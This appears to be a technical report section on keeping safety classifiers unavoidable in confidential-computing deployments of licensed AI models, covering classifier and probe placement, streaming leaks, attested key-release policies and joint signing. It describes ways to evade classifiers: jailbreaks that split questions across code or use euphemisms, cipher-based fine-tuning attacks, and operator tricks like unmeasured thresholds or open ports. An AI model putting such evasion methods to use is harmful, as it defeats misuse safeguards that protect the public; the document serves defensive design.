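- Conditions are facts about the surroundings, such as the time, the place or whether the system is under attack.

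They also let attributes change as a result of use. A customer with an allowance of 1,000 requests has 999 after the first one, and the next decision uses the new number. This fits quotas and expiring licences much better than a single decision at key release, but it also makes the rules harder to specify. *Specifying a Usage Control System* identifies continuous control, obligations and simultaneous requests as sources of difficulty. Simultaneous requests would be a problem for the national cloud if several of its 20 copies each accepted a customer's final permitted request at once.

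Park and Sandhu noted that the system needs a trusted source for each attribute and a trusted way to change it, but they left both to whoever builds the system. In the national cloud, a rule that admits only hospitals is therefore no more reliable than the person who decides which customers count as hospitals.

Park and Sandhu's model helps less with what happens after a request is served. A requirement that falls due later, such as a monthly report, can affect only future requests, and their core model omits such requirements. The stack could refuse further service to a customer who had resold outputs, but only after someone reported the resale.

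In principle, an owner can control how an object is used after sending it out, as long as trusted software on the receiving machine enforces the rules. Attested key release does this for the weights, which stay inside the TEE, but the model's answers leave the TEE as ordinary text. To control the answers in the same way, the owner would need trusted software on every computer that displayed them, and a customer could still copy an answer from the screen by hand.

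## Place the safety classifier where no request can avoid it

Enforcing licence terms about the content of requests requires a classifier that judges every prompt and answer. Attestation can prove that the serving stack contains this classifier, but not that every request reaches it. If the software that runs the model also listens on a second network port, anyone who finds that port can bypass the classifier. The model owner therefore has to choose where the classifier runs and then close every other route to the model.

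### Four places to run it

A classifier can run in a gateway in front of the model, in a container beside it, as a stage inside the inference program, or as a small probe that reads the model's activations. A container is a program packaged with its own files and libraries. Activations are the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text.

| Placement | Isolation from the inference program | Added delay | Ease of update | What to measure |
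|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway on another machine | Strong, because they share no memory | A network trip plus the classifier's own time | Easiest, because the model can keep running | The gateway's own TEE, and the rule that makes the model refuse other callers |
| Companion container in the same confidential virtual machine | Moderate, because only the operating system separates them | Mostly the classifier's own time | Moderate. The inference program stays the same, but the machine's measurement changes | Both containers, and the settings that decide what may start and connect |
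| Stage inside the inference program | Weak, because one bug can affect both | The classifier's own time | Hard, because each change means rebuilding the program | The whole program, with the classifier's weights and thresholds |
| Probe on activations | Weak, for the same reason | Very small | Hardest, because a new model version may need a new probe | The probe, its threshold, the layers it reads, and the exact versions of the model and inference program |

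A gateway suits an organisation that serves several models, since one classifier can cover all of them. But in NVIDIA's reference architecture the gateway belongs to the application developer, who could remove a classifier that the model owner wanted. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* also requires any component that can read unencrypted prompts or responses to sit inside the attested boundary, so a gateway classifier would need to run in a TEE.

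*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes an attested gateway of this kind for services that pass requests on to AI companies. The gateway relays content unchanged, because rewriting it would break tool calls, the structured messages a model uses to operate other software. A classifier in such a gateway should therefore block a whole message rather than remove the offending words.

A companion container avoids the network trip, but the owner must control what else can start inside the same TEE. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* treats the runtime policy for a group of protected containers as part of the trust boundary, and the platform operator helps control that policy. If the evidence did not cover the policy, an operator could start a third container that sent requests directly to the model.

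Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. Their TEE measures a wrapper program that contains a safety check. The wrapper loads a developer's private agent (software that uses a model to carry out tasks) and passes the agent's inputs and outputs through the check. The measurement does not cover the agent, so an agent that could run commands inside the TEE might bypass the check. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only prompts and other material that cannot run as code. A model owner could apply the same limit to plug-ins an operator wants to add to a licensed stack.

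Putting the classifier inside the inference program makes it easy to hold back each piece of an answer until the classifier passes it. However, an attacker who used a malformed request to take over the inference program would also control the classifier.

A probe needs by far the least computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. The simplest kind multiplies them by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

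Probes also depend on small details of the inference program. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source tool for running probes inside vLLM, a widely used inference program. To save time, vLLM postpones one addition in Llama-family models, so a simple probe would read the wrong numbers without producing an error message. The tool does the addition itself and checks that Khatri has tested the version of vLLM in use. A measurement would not reveal this kind of mistake, so the owner has to test the probe and the inference program together before approving them.

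*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that each probe also fits one saved version of a model's weights. An owner who ships a new version has to retest the old probe and may have to train another. For the national cloud, a sensible choice would be a probe inside the inference program to screen everything with little compute, and a larger classifier in a companion container to check the doubtful cases.

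### Prompts, answers and whole conversations

An input check can stop a request before the model generates a response. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studied only input checks, and its findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. An input check cannot catch a harmful answer to a prompt that looked innocent, so most designs check the output as well.

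*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, later attacked this design and found weaknesses that came from checking prompts and answers separately. Some attackers scattered a question across several functions in a piece of code and told the model to reassemble and answer it. Others had the model refer to chemicals as "food flavorings", so that the answer seemed harmless to a classifier that had not read the prompt.

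Cunningham and colleagues replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It first checks the prompt alone, then rechecks the exchange as each batch of new tokens arrives. In their tests, attackers found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt.

Some misuse only becomes clear over many messages, especially when an agent works on a long task. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built for this at the AI company Reflection AI. The probe updates a small running summary of the conversation at every token, so each score also depends on earlier messages.

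In the national cloud, a user's next message may go to a different one of the 20 copies. If the user's software resends the whole conversation each time, the new copy's classifier can read all of it. If the service stores the conversation, the stored text must move to the new copy's TEE, or reconnecting would reset the check. Under either arrangement, the stack would also have to keep a history for each account to catch somebody who spreads a task over ten separate conversations.

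### Output checks on streamed answers

Chat services usually stream an answer, sending each token as the model produces it, and they cannot take back text that has reached the user. The safest output check would hold the whole answer until the classifier has checked it. But at 50 tokens a second, a user would wait 12 seconds for the first word of a 600-token answer. Checking and releasing 25 tokens at a time would cut that wait to about half a second.

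Sharma and colleagues trained their output classifier to estimate, at every token, whether the complete answer would be harmful. When the estimate crosses a threshold, the service stops the stream. In one test, an attacker's apparent success came from an error in the software around the classifier. The error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, which is enough for a paragraph of instructions.

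Khatri describes a smaller leak of the same kind in vLLM. The program schedules a whole step of work before it checks for cancelled requests, so an answer stops at least one token late, and a few tokens late under heavy load. The stack can prevent both leaks by continuing to generate tokens but holding each one in the TEE until its own score arrives. A late stop then wastes a little computing time, but the user receives nothing extra.

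Alfano and colleagues measured how much waiting for scores in this way slows a system. They ran Reflection AI's Beam model on four GPUs for up to 64 simultaneous users. At 64 users, a probe that shared one of those GPUs reduced total output by 4.8% and raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. With a fifth GPU reserved for the probe, total output fell by only 0.6%, but average output per GPU across all five fell by about a fifth.

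In this benchmark, the client software held the tokens back until the scores arrived. That is good enough for measuring speed, but in a licensed deployment the operator or user could rewrite the client to show tokens without waiting for the scores, so the step that releases tokens has to run inside the TEE.

### What current classifiers cost in compute

The classifiers that Sharma and colleagues proposed for practical use in 2025 added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Their successor screens everything with a probe and keeps the expensive classifier for suspicious cases:

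1. While the model reads a prompt and writes an answer, a linear probe scores each token. The system uses a running average, so one odd token is unlikely to trigger it.
2. If the average stays below a threshold, the answer continues and nothing else runs.
3. If the average crosses the threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from its small Claude Haiku 4.5 model.
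4. The system adds 55% of the probe's score to 45% of the classifier's score and uses the total to decide whether to block the exchange.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the compute used by the classifiers in four designs:

| Design | Compute, with the older design as 100% |
|---|---|
| Older design, with separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% |
| One exchange classifier for everything | 150% |
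| A small classifier for everything and a larger one for about 10% of exchanges | 27.8% |
| A probe for everything and a larger classifier for about 5.5% of exchanges | 3.5% |

Checking in two stages accounts for only part of the saving in compute. A newer model and more efficient software had already cut the larger classifier's compute to about a third. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the final system uses roughly 1% as much compute as running the model.

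Kramár and colleagues' two-stage system allows a prompt with a very low probe score, blocks one with a very high score, and sends only those in between to a full language model. In one comparison, this combination made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Anthropic's system, by contrast, never blocks an exchange on the probe's score alone, so a harmless request that the probe flags can still be allowed.

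At a rate of 5.5%, the national cloud would send 110,000 exchanges a day to the larger classifier. Each of the 20 copies would send one about every 16 seconds on average. The operator might reasonably want all 20 copies to share a classifier on another machine, since a separate classifier beside each copy would often sit idle.

The rate could also be higher than Anthropic's, which comes from a month of ordinary traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did, and the national cloud serves hospitals, which may send many such questions. The operator should give the larger classifier enough capacity for busy hours at its own site, because a stack that fails closed will block users' requests when that classifier cannot keep up.

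### Published designs that put classifiers in TEEs

The closest published design to a licensed stack with a built-in classifier is difflabai's GitHub project *confidential-safety*. It checks the prompt before deciding whether to run the model, then checks the answer before deciding whether to release, edit or block it. All of this happens inside a TEE, whose measurement covers the rules. For agents, the project also monitors each session for sequences such as scanning a network, listing its weak points and then attacking one.

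The project is useful as a list of requirements, but it is far from a finished product. Its GitHub page shows three commits (saved sets of changes), no releases, and no test results. An owner would have to build and test most of such a system before trusting it with a frontier model.

Jin and colleagues' wrapper has had more testing. They changed a line of the safety check in ten trials, and each time the measurement no longer matched. Running in a TEE made answers and checks 25% to 38% slower. But their experiments used a TEE on an ordinary processor and called the main language model through an outside service, so they did not test a large model and its classifier together on protected GPUs.

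Larger companies have published less about this combination. None of the eight steps in NVIDIA's flow from incoming request to key release is a safety classifier. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, an OpenAI talk, Tetali calls private guardrails of this kind "an open area of exploration". The classifiers Anthropic tested on its own traffic are much more mature, but those tests do not show how the classifiers would hold up against an operator who controls the machines.

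### Binding the classifier to the model

The sequence below combines the encryption from Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design with the checks from difflabai's project. In it, the classifier stage is the program that receives requests, runs the classifiers and sends back answers.

1. **Only the classifier stage can decrypt requests.** The attestation evidence includes its public key, as in the key release. The user's software checks the evidence and encrypts each request with that key.
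2. **The inference program accepts connections only from the classifier stage.** If both run in one virtual machine, they can use a local connection with no network port. If they run on separate machines, each must check the other's attestation and accept only a key that appears in it.
3. **The classifier stage encrypts the answer after the output check.** The inference program hands it the unencrypted answer over the protected connection and never holds the key for replying to the user.
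4. **No other endpoint exposes the model.** An endpoint is an address at which software accepts requests. Pattern Labs and Anthropic allow the TEE one predefined tunnel to the outside, and the owner has to check everything that can travel through it.
5. **The stack fails closed.** If a check is missing or broken, or gives no result, the user gets an error message instead of an answer.

The restriction on connections does most to stop an operator from avoiding the classifier. An operator can write its own prompts, so it doesn't need to decrypt anyone else's, and if the inference program had an open port, the operator could send prompts straight to it. The request key instead stops the operator from reading a customer's prompt or diverting it to another program.

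Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a simpler arrangement, in which the operator decrypts requests as they arrive and forwards them to the TEE. The classifier would still check every request as long as the inference program refused any request that hadn't come through the classifier. However, customers would lose their privacy from the operator.

### One request through the national cloud

Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks whether two drugs are safe to take together. The hospital's software has already checked the attestation evidence from one of the 20 copies, so it encrypts the question with that copy's public key. It also includes a key for the reply. The operator's gateway confirms that the hospital is a customer and forwards the message without being able to read it.

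Inside the TEE, the classifier stage decrypts the question, does not flag it, and passes it to the inference program. The probe scores each token as the model writes its answer. Suppose the score crosses the threshold at the 40th token because drug interactions resemble some prohibited chemistry. The stack then holds back the following tokens while the larger classifier checks the question and the answer so far. It classifies them as harmless, and the classifier stage encrypts the waiting tokens and sends them to the pharmacist, who notices a short pause.

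If the question had been about making a nerve agent, the first check would probably have stopped it. If an attacker had disguised the question well enough to pass that check, the probe and the larger classifier could still have flagged the answer while the model was writing it, but the attacker would have kept any text released before the flag. A disguise that got past every check would have succeeded no matter how well the owner had built the connections.

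### When a check fails

**The classifier crashes.** The inference program loses its only caller and can't send an answer anywhere else. The stack discards unreleased tokens, ends the user's stream with an error and restarts the classifier. Meanwhile, the operator's gateway can send new requests to the other 19 copies. The software that restarts the classifier must never connect users directly to the model, even to keep the service going.

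**The classifier times out.** Whoever configures Undercurrent chooses what happens when a probe takes too long. The setting `continue` lets the answer proceed, which Khatri considers suitable for monitoring quality, while `abort` stops it, which suits a safety check. With `continue`, an attacker could get past the probe by finding a prompt that slows it down enough to time out. The choice is a single word in a settings file, so the owner has to include that file in the measurement.

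By default, Undercurrent also drops the time limit after five timeouts or errors in a row and goes back to waiting for as long as the probe takes. It logs a warning, but the `abort` setting for timeouts no longer applies. The owner would have to test what happens in that mode when a probe crashes or never replies.

Waiting is also awkward in vLLM because the program processes many users' requests together, so a pause for one probe delays everybody in the batch. Khatri's alternative is to run the probe separately from the model, but by default this mode discards the oldest data when its queue fills up. That is acceptable for gathering statistics, but in a safety check the stack must withhold any token without a score.

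Failing closed also loses the operator goodwill among its customers. If only one check in 10,000 timed out, the national cloud would wrongly refuse 200 requests a day, and its staff would soon want the setting changed. The owner is more likely to keep the setting in place if the classifier has enough spare capacity to make timeouts rare.

**If the classifier sits on another machine**, the exchange has to cross a network that the operator controls. The stack should encrypt the exchange for the other machine's TEE and accept only a signed verdict in return. In difflabai's design, each classifier signs its verdicts with a key that belongs to its TEE, and the pipeline checks both the signature and the attestation. The verdict should also include a hash of the exact text and a fresh challenge like the one in the key release, so the operator cannot attach an old "allow" verdict to a harmful question.

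An operator cannot get an unchecked answer by cutting the connection, because that stops the service. But if all 20 copies share that classifier, a single fault would affect every exchange that needed a second check, so the national cloud would need at least one spare.

Jin and colleagues' experiments show how much a remote classifier can weaken the proof. They judged content with Meta's Llama Guard 3, which they accessed through another company's service. Their attestation covered the code that sent the text and acted on the reply, but not the classifier itself, so anyone checking the proof had to decide separately whether to trust that company.

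### Models that run on several servers

The largest models may not fit on one server, so operators divide the weights among several. One server usually receives the request and passes intermediate results to the others, so the others also accept work over the network. If one of them accepts work from any machine on that network, an operator could connect a server of its own in place of the first, without a classifier, and still use the rest of the model.

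The owner therefore has to attest every server that holds part of the weights. Each of these servers should refuse to work with a front server that hasn't proved it runs the approved classifier stage. The key broker can help by releasing keys only to a complete set of approved servers.

The links between servers carry intermediate results from which someone might recover a prompt or an answer. NVIDIA says these results must stay inside the attested boundary, along with the KV cache, the model's stored working memory of a conversation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design does not cover the security of links between GPUs, so an owner who follows their paper has to find out from the hardware makers how the chosen links protect that data.

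Probes need extra work too, since each server may hold only part of the activations. By default, Undercurrent does not run when vLLM divides a model among several workers. A user can override this, and the tool then merges the workers' results. The owner should test the merging on the same number of servers as the operator will use, because tests on one server would not reveal merging errors.

### Batch, embedding, fine-tuning and administrative interfaces

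Inference programs often include ways to reach the model other than chat, and the owner has to remove each one or put it behind the same checks as chat.

| Interface | How it could avoid the classifier | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Batch jobs, which process a file of requests later | The job reads prompts from storage and never passes through the chat service | Send each prompt through the classifier stage, and check each complete answer before saving it |
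| Embeddings, which turn text into numbers for use in search | An output classifier for text cannot interpret the numbers | Check the input, or leave the interface out if the licence does not need it |
| Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a customer's data | The customer can weaken refusals or change the activations that a probe reads | Serve the new model only through the classifier stage, and test the probe again |
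| Administrative tools | An engineer can call the model directly or read its memory | Leave them out of the approved software |

Batch jobs are the easiest to handle. Nobody is watching the answer appear, so the classifier can check all of it before any is released. A batch job can also wait if the classifier is busy, whereas a chat user would get an error.

Fine-tuning is much harder to safeguard because the customer supplies both the training data and the later prompts. An attacker can write harmful training examples in a cipher that a content filter cannot interpret, then use the same cipher to prompt the fine-tuned model. The owner should therefore not rely only on checking the training data. The larger classifier still works after fine-tuning, although the cipher might defeat it too. If the owner cannot test each customer's fine-tuned model, it can exclude fine-tuning from the licence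 and leave the training code out of the stack.

Administrative access is easy to overlook because engineers need it when something breaks. NVIDIA recommends an image with no unnecessary packages and no interactive administrator login. The parties approve any emergency ("break-glass") access separately. A cautious owner would make the stack erase the weights and their key from memory before opening this access. The engineer could then repair the machine but not query the model, and the stack would have to pass attestation again to get the key back.

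The operator still needs to know which of the 20 copies are working, so one health-check endpoint has to stay open. It should report only whether the copy is ready, and report "not ready" whenever the classifier is down, even if the model is running.

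## Write the key-release policy

An inference program that accepts requests only from the classifier achieves little unless the operator has to run it. The release policy therefore makes running it a condition of getting the key. The operator can change any part of the serving stack that the policy doesn't cover and still use the model, so the owner has to decide how the key broker will check each part.

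### What the policy has to cover

The table lists the parts of the national cloud's stack that could let a prohibited answer through.

| Part | How the broker can check it | What the operator could do if the policy omitted it |
|---|---|---|
| Boot image (the operating system and startup code inside the TEE) | The TEE's hardware and firmware measure it at launch | Start a system that skips all the later checks |
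| Inference program | The boot image hashes it before starting it | Install a version that accepts prompts from anyone |
| Classifier program | The boot image hashes it before starting it | Install a program that labels everything harmless |
| Classifier's weights | Measured code checks their hash or the owner's signature | Load an untrained classifier into the approved program |
| Thresholds and category list | They sit in a measured file, or measured code checks the file that holds them | Run the approved classifier but never block anything |
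| Network rules | They sit in the boot image or in a measured program | Open a port that leads straight to the model |
| GPU state | The GPU signs evidence about its firmware and confidential mode | Copy the decrypted weights from GPU memory and run them elsewhere without a classifier |

The model's own weights need an entry too, because a probe trained on one version may misread another.

Thresholds are easy to forget because engineers usually store settings outside the program so that they can change them without rebuilding it. Besides the score at which the classifier blocks, the settings that matter include the categories it looks for, whether the stack blocks a flagged answer or only logs it, what happens after a timeout, and how much text the classifier reads. If the operator could limit the classifier to the first 100 tokens of a prompt, users could put their real question later in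 the prompt.

Any rule that keeps users away from the model has to be inside the measured software, for example in the inference program's own list of permitted callers. NVIDIA's *Network and Service Integration* recommends sensible network rules, which allow incoming requests only from approved callers and outgoing connections only to a few services such as attestation and key release. But NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, a form for recording what a site has installed, assigns the network to the platform operator and security team. Many sites manage their containers with Kubernetes, which normally applies network rules outside the TEE, so an operator could relax those rules without changing any measurement.

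The policy should not rely on a program's account name either. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that in ordinary Kubernetes key release, a program presents a service account and receives whatever secrets that account is allowed to have. This depends on trusting the software that controls the cluster. In the national cloud, the operator runs that software and could give the right account to a stack with no classifier.

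### How a file gets into the evidence

A starting machine can combine the hashes of many files into one running measurement, M, by repeating this step for each file:

M_new = H(M_old ‖ H(file))

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Software can add another file to M, but it cannot set M to a value of its choice. An operator who loads a weaker classifier therefore cannot restore the approved value afterwards. Loading the right files in the wrong order also gives a different value.

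The weights of a classifier with 4 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up about 8 GB. The startup code can hash all of them before continuing, or it can use dm-verity, a Linux feature that NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* lists for the operating system inside the TEE. With dm-verity, the owner divides a disk image into small blocks and hashes each block, then repeatedly hashes groups of hashes until only one "root" hash remains. Only the root has to be in the measurement. The operating system checks each block against the root when reading it, so it also catches changes made to the disk after startup.

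The policy can also control a file whose hash does not appear in the evidence. For example, the measured classifier program can contain the owner's public key and stop unless that key verifies the signature on its settings file. The evidence identifies only the program, but the broker can infer that the owner signed any settings in use, because the program would otherwise have stopped.

The stack should load and check the classifier and its settings first, and request the key to the model last. Otherwise, the operator could supply a different settings file after the broker had already decided to release the key. For the same reason, the classifier should read its settings once and keep them in protected memory. If it reread the file every minute, the operator could start with the approved settings and replace them a minute later.

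### Exact hashes or signed releases

A policy can list the exact hashes it accepts, or it can name a public key and accept anything that key has signed.

With exact hashes, the owner knows which files every approved copy is running. But the owner must write a new policy for every change, and the number of entries can grow quickly. Suppose the owner supports three boot images, four inference programs, five classifiers and two settings files. If the evidence contains one combined measurement, the policy needs up to 120 entries (3 × 4 × 5 × 2). If the evidence contains a separate measurement for each of the four parts, 14 entries are enough, but they also allow combinations that nobody has tested, such as a new inference program with a probe that reads it wrongly. The owner can prevent this by listing interdependent parts as a set.

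Accepting signed files is more convenient because the owner can send out an improved classifier without changing the policy. But the stack will then accept every file the key has ever signed, including last year's classifier, which is a problem for updates, and any test build in which an engineer had turned blocking off. A thief who stole the signing key could approve a classifier that blocks nothing. If the evidence shows only the measured program that checks signatures, the broker could not tell that classifier from a real one.

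A site can combine the two methods. NVIDIA's template has the model provider sign the workload image (the package that contains the inference program) to show who approved it, and records the image's hash to identify the exact image. The hash is also safer than a name such as "classifier:latest", because whoever controls the image storage can attach that name to a different file.

For the national cloud, exact hashes make sense for the boot image, the inference program and the classifier program, because these components enforce everything else and should rarely change. The classifier's weights and settings will probably change more often, so the owner could sign them with a dedicated key. The stack could also report their hashes so that the broker can still refuse a particular file.

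### Who should sign the policy

If the model owner signs the policy alone, it can approve a new stack within hours of finding a weakness. The operator and its customers then have to trust that the new stack does not leak their data. They can refuse to install a new stack, but only if they examine each one in time.

Under joint signing, neither the owner nor the operator can approve a stack alone. The operator can have its engineers inspect a build before signing, and the owner can make sure the build contains the classifier. However, either can also block changes. An operator that found a new classifier too strict could decline to sign, and the old one would remain approved.

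One way to limit this is to require both signatures to add a build but only the owner's to remove one. The owner could then withdraw a faulty classifier without permission. A government might object, since the same power would let a foreign company stop a national service from restarting. The government could ask for a notice period, but a faulty classifier would stay approved until it ended.

In the national cloud, the security agency that runs the key broker would be a better second signer than the operator. It can examine the software on behalf of the ministries and hospitals, and it has less to gain from a weak classifier than a company that sells access to the model. The state could press the agency to withhold its signature, but the agency cannot add a stack without the owner's signature.

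### The Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest uses joint signatures of this kind. OPAQUE released it in September 2026 as a developer preview, with a specification, a software kit and tests. Its main purpose is to prevent theft. OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, told Pogorelec that it "protects the model from the customer".

The manifest is a file that identifies a model's weights and sets the conditions for unlocking them. As Siddique explains for the Agentic AI Foundation, it is signed by both the model's builder and a custodian, who runs the key-release service. The conditions include the approved measurements of the serving image and the kinds of hardware evidence the broker must require. The manifest can also link, through OpenSSF Model Signing, to a record of where the weights came from.

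When a stack requests the key, the broker confirms that it has approved the manifest and that the stack's measurement is in the manifest's accepted set. As in the basic key release, it also checks the hardware evidence, the challenge and any revocations. It requires GPU evidence if the manifest specifies it. The broker then seals the key to the stack that supplied the evidence, a step OPAQUE calls channel binding.

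The broker stores the identity of the manifest it will accept, which engineers call pinning, and ignores any other manifest a caller supplies. Checking for valid signatures is not enough, because an operator could generate two key pairs, call one "builder" and the other "custodian", and validly sign a manifest that accepts a stack with no classifier. In the national cloud, the agency should not be able to change the stored identity without the owner's signature.

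Siddique demonstrated one approved and one refused request using version 0.28.2 of the kit. The program confirmed both signatures and pinned the manifest, then refused the changed stack with the message `measurement not in accepted_measurements`. This message helps an operator who has installed the wrong version by accident.

The demonstration is weak evidence about a real deployment, though. Pogorelec reports that the public example runs the broker and the protected workload in one ordinary Python process, so the example supplied the "measurement" itself, and no chip hashed any software to produce it.

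The public tests have the same limitation. The 91 cases (32 at the first level, 37 at the second, 12 at the third and 10 at the fourth) cover the manifest's signatures, the release decision, custody while the model runs and the treatment of models derived from the original. Siddique calls the run a self-test, not independent certification. The tests of CPU evidence use made-up certificate authorities. Someone writing another broker can still use the public tests to check whether it makes the same decisions as OPAQUE's.

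OPAQUE also told Pogorelec that two independent builds of the kit gave identical output across 5,948 files. Reproducible builds would help the national agency confirm that the published source code matches the kit it installs.

A model owner could use the manifest to require a classifier by putting the classifier inside the serving image. If the thresholds were in a separate file, the list of approved image measurements would not cover them.

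### NVIDIA's reference architecture

NVIDIA's 2026 reference architecture describes a larger system, from the servers to the staff who run them. It has separate editions for virtual machines and Kubernetes. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction*, the provider does not see the inputs or outputs, so any classifier it wants has to be in the software it ships.

In the virtual-machine edition, the model provider builds and signs the guest image, which contains everything that runs inside the virtual machine. According to NVIDIA, the provider also sends its keys and release policy to a key-management service on the customer's site. Because the provider alone decides what goes into the measured image, it can fairly easily include a classifier.

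The Kubernetes edition runs each protected pod, a group of containers that Kubernetes starts together, inside its own small confidential virtual machine. The model provider builds the workload image, but a supplier of confidential-computing software provides the guest image underneath. The evidence has to cover both images, the CPU, the GPU, the workload's identity and a runtime policy that restricts what the pod may do. The open-source version reached general release in May 2026, and NVIDIA considers it ready for production. In Red Hat's version, support for confidential GPUs was still a technology preview.

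In the virtual-machine edition, NVIDIA mentions content safeguards only when it lists "guardrails" among the model-server features that are out of scope. In the Kubernetes edition, NVIDIA lists the contents of the workload image as the inference server, startup logic, model-loading code, certificate handling and health endpoints, with no classifier. The limitations in NVIDIA's *Limitations and Open Questions* (2026) concern container software and server settings rather than misuse of the model.

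An owner can still add a classifier. The provider controls the workload image, and NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* calls for evidence about both the software and the "approved launch configuration", which could include the classifier's settings. The architecture supplies most of what an owner needs to enforce the use of a classifier, but the owner has to define the requirement.

The owner must also decide who supplies the expected measurements. In NVIDIA's trust model, the model owner defines the approved measurements, and a key-release authority manages the reference values that the verifier uses. But in NVIDIA's step-by-step flow, the platform operator and the confidential-computing supplier register the reference values, including those for the workload image. That is reasonable if the operator only wants to keep the service running, but an operator that wanted to remove the classifier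 could register the measurement of a stack without one. The national cloud's broker should therefore accept a reference value only if it appears in a policy that the owner has signed.

In NVIDIA's sample configuration, the release-policy entry lists the CPU's security state and the GPU's reference measurements. The guest image's hash must also be recorded before production use, and the workload image has a separate row. An owner who adapts the template should confirm that the policy checks all four, because a genuine, fully updated chip will also run a stack that has no classifier.

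The GPU entry has to match the hardware. NVIDIA's first release used one confidential mode for a single H100 or H200 and another when one virtual machine used all the GPUs in a server. That release did not support mixing protected and unprotected GPUs in the same server or dividing one GPU among several virtual machines. The national cloud's policy should name the mode its servers need rather than accept any GPU that reports some form of protection.

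### Which containers and settings may run

In the Kubernetes edition, the operator's software runs outside the confidential virtual machine but can still send it instructions to start a container, attach a file or run a command, for example. A small program inside the virtual machine, the Kata agent, carries them out. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* lists a policy for this agent among the virtual machine's contents. This policy prevents the operator from using the agent to start a different program.

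A tool called genpolicy can write the policy from a description of the pod, as a set of rules in the Rego language. For each permitted container, the rules can fix the image's hash, the command that starts the container, its environment variables (settings a program reads at startup) and the places where files may be attached. The agent checks each instruction against the rules and refuses any that the rules do not allow.

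The rules should also forbid `exec`, the Kubernetes command for running something inside a container that has already started. An engineer could use it to edit the classifier's settings after the key release. NVIDIA's template forbids `exec`, remote login and administrator shells.

The operator's side supplies this policy at launch, so the operator could replace it with one that permits everything, and the agent would enforce the replacement. To prevent this, AMD's and Intel's evidence includes a field that the host fills in at launch and cannot change later. The launch software puts a hash of the startup data, which includes the policy, in that field. Software inside the guest confirms that the policy it received matches the hash, and the broker confirms that the hash is on the owner's list. Without the broker's check, the operator could still replace the policy. NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment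 Detail Checklist* calls this mechanism "initdata policy binding" and leaves the details to the documentation of Trustee, the open-source attestation and key-release software.

These rules limit which containers may run, but they may not force the operator to start all of them. An operator could start the inference container without the classifier container, and the broker might still release the key because the guest image and policy would have the approved hashes. The operator would get no answers if the inference program accepted requests only from the classifier stage, so that restriction belongs in the measured software. For extra protection, the owner can have the classifier stage request the key after its classifier loads, so that the weights stay encrypted if that stage never starts.

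A policy that looks strict can also leave some settings unchecked. A rule may allow a settings file at a certain path regardless of its contents, or allow any value for an environment variable called `BLOCK_THRESHOLD`. The owner has to read the finished rules because the automatic tool does not identify which settings matter for safety.

### Three launches of the same model

Suppose the national cloud's classifier scores each exchange from 0 to 1 and blocks it at 0.6 or above. The owner's first key-release policy lists the hashes of the boot image, the runtime policy, both programs and the classifier's weights, and requires the right GPU mode. The threshold is in `filter.yaml`, which the operator's Kubernetes system attaches at launch. The runtime policy permits the file without checking its contents.

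The operator launches one copy of the model in three ways:

| Launch | What the operator does | Evidence | First policy | Corrected policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Starts the approved stack with the threshold at 0.6 | Matches | Key released | Key released |
| B | Removes the classifier and changes the inference program and runtime policy to work without it | Two hashes differ | Key refused | Key refused |
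| C | Starts the approved stack with the threshold at 1.1 | Matches under the first policy | **Key wrongly released** | Key refused |

Launch B fails because the changed inference program and runtime policy are not on the list. In launch C, every file on the list is correct, and the broker follows its policy. But no score can reach 1.1, so the classifier will examine about 100,000 requests a day on that copy and block none. The health check will still report that the classifier is working. A change from 0.6 to 0.9 might be even harder to notice, because the classifier would still block the most obvious requests.

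The simplest correction is to move `filter.yaml` into the classifier's image, so that a new threshold changes the image's hash. The owner would then have to rebuild the image for every adjustment. If the owner expects to adjust the settings often, it can keep the file separate and make four changes:

1. The owner signs each settings file. The measured classifier program contains the matching public key and stops if the signature is missing or wrong.
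2. The program has no default threshold. Otherwise the operator could delete the file and get whatever value a programmer had once chosen for testing.
3. The program reads the file once, before it requests the key, and ignores later changes.
4. The evidence includes the file's hash, and the release policy lists the hashes that this customer may use.

The operator's version of `filter.yaml` now fails the signature check, so the stack stops without requesting the key. The list of hashes lets the broker reject a file that the owner signed for a different deployment. Suppose the owner has signed a file with a threshold of 0.9 for a security laboratory in another country, and the operator obtains a copy and uses it in the national cloud. The signature is genuine, but the broker refuses to release the key because the file's hash is not on the national cloud's list.

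The operator may have good reasons to want a stricter filter, for example for a service that schools use. The owner can allow this without approving each change. The measured program could read an additional, unsigned file from the operator and apply the lower of the two thresholds:

threshold in use = min(owner's threshold, operator's threshold)

If the operator enters 0.4, the stack uses 0.4, but if the operator enters 1.1, the stack still uses 0.6. The same approach works for categories if the operator can add them but not remove any. A stricter filter will catch more harmless requests, but the operator can reverse its own change.

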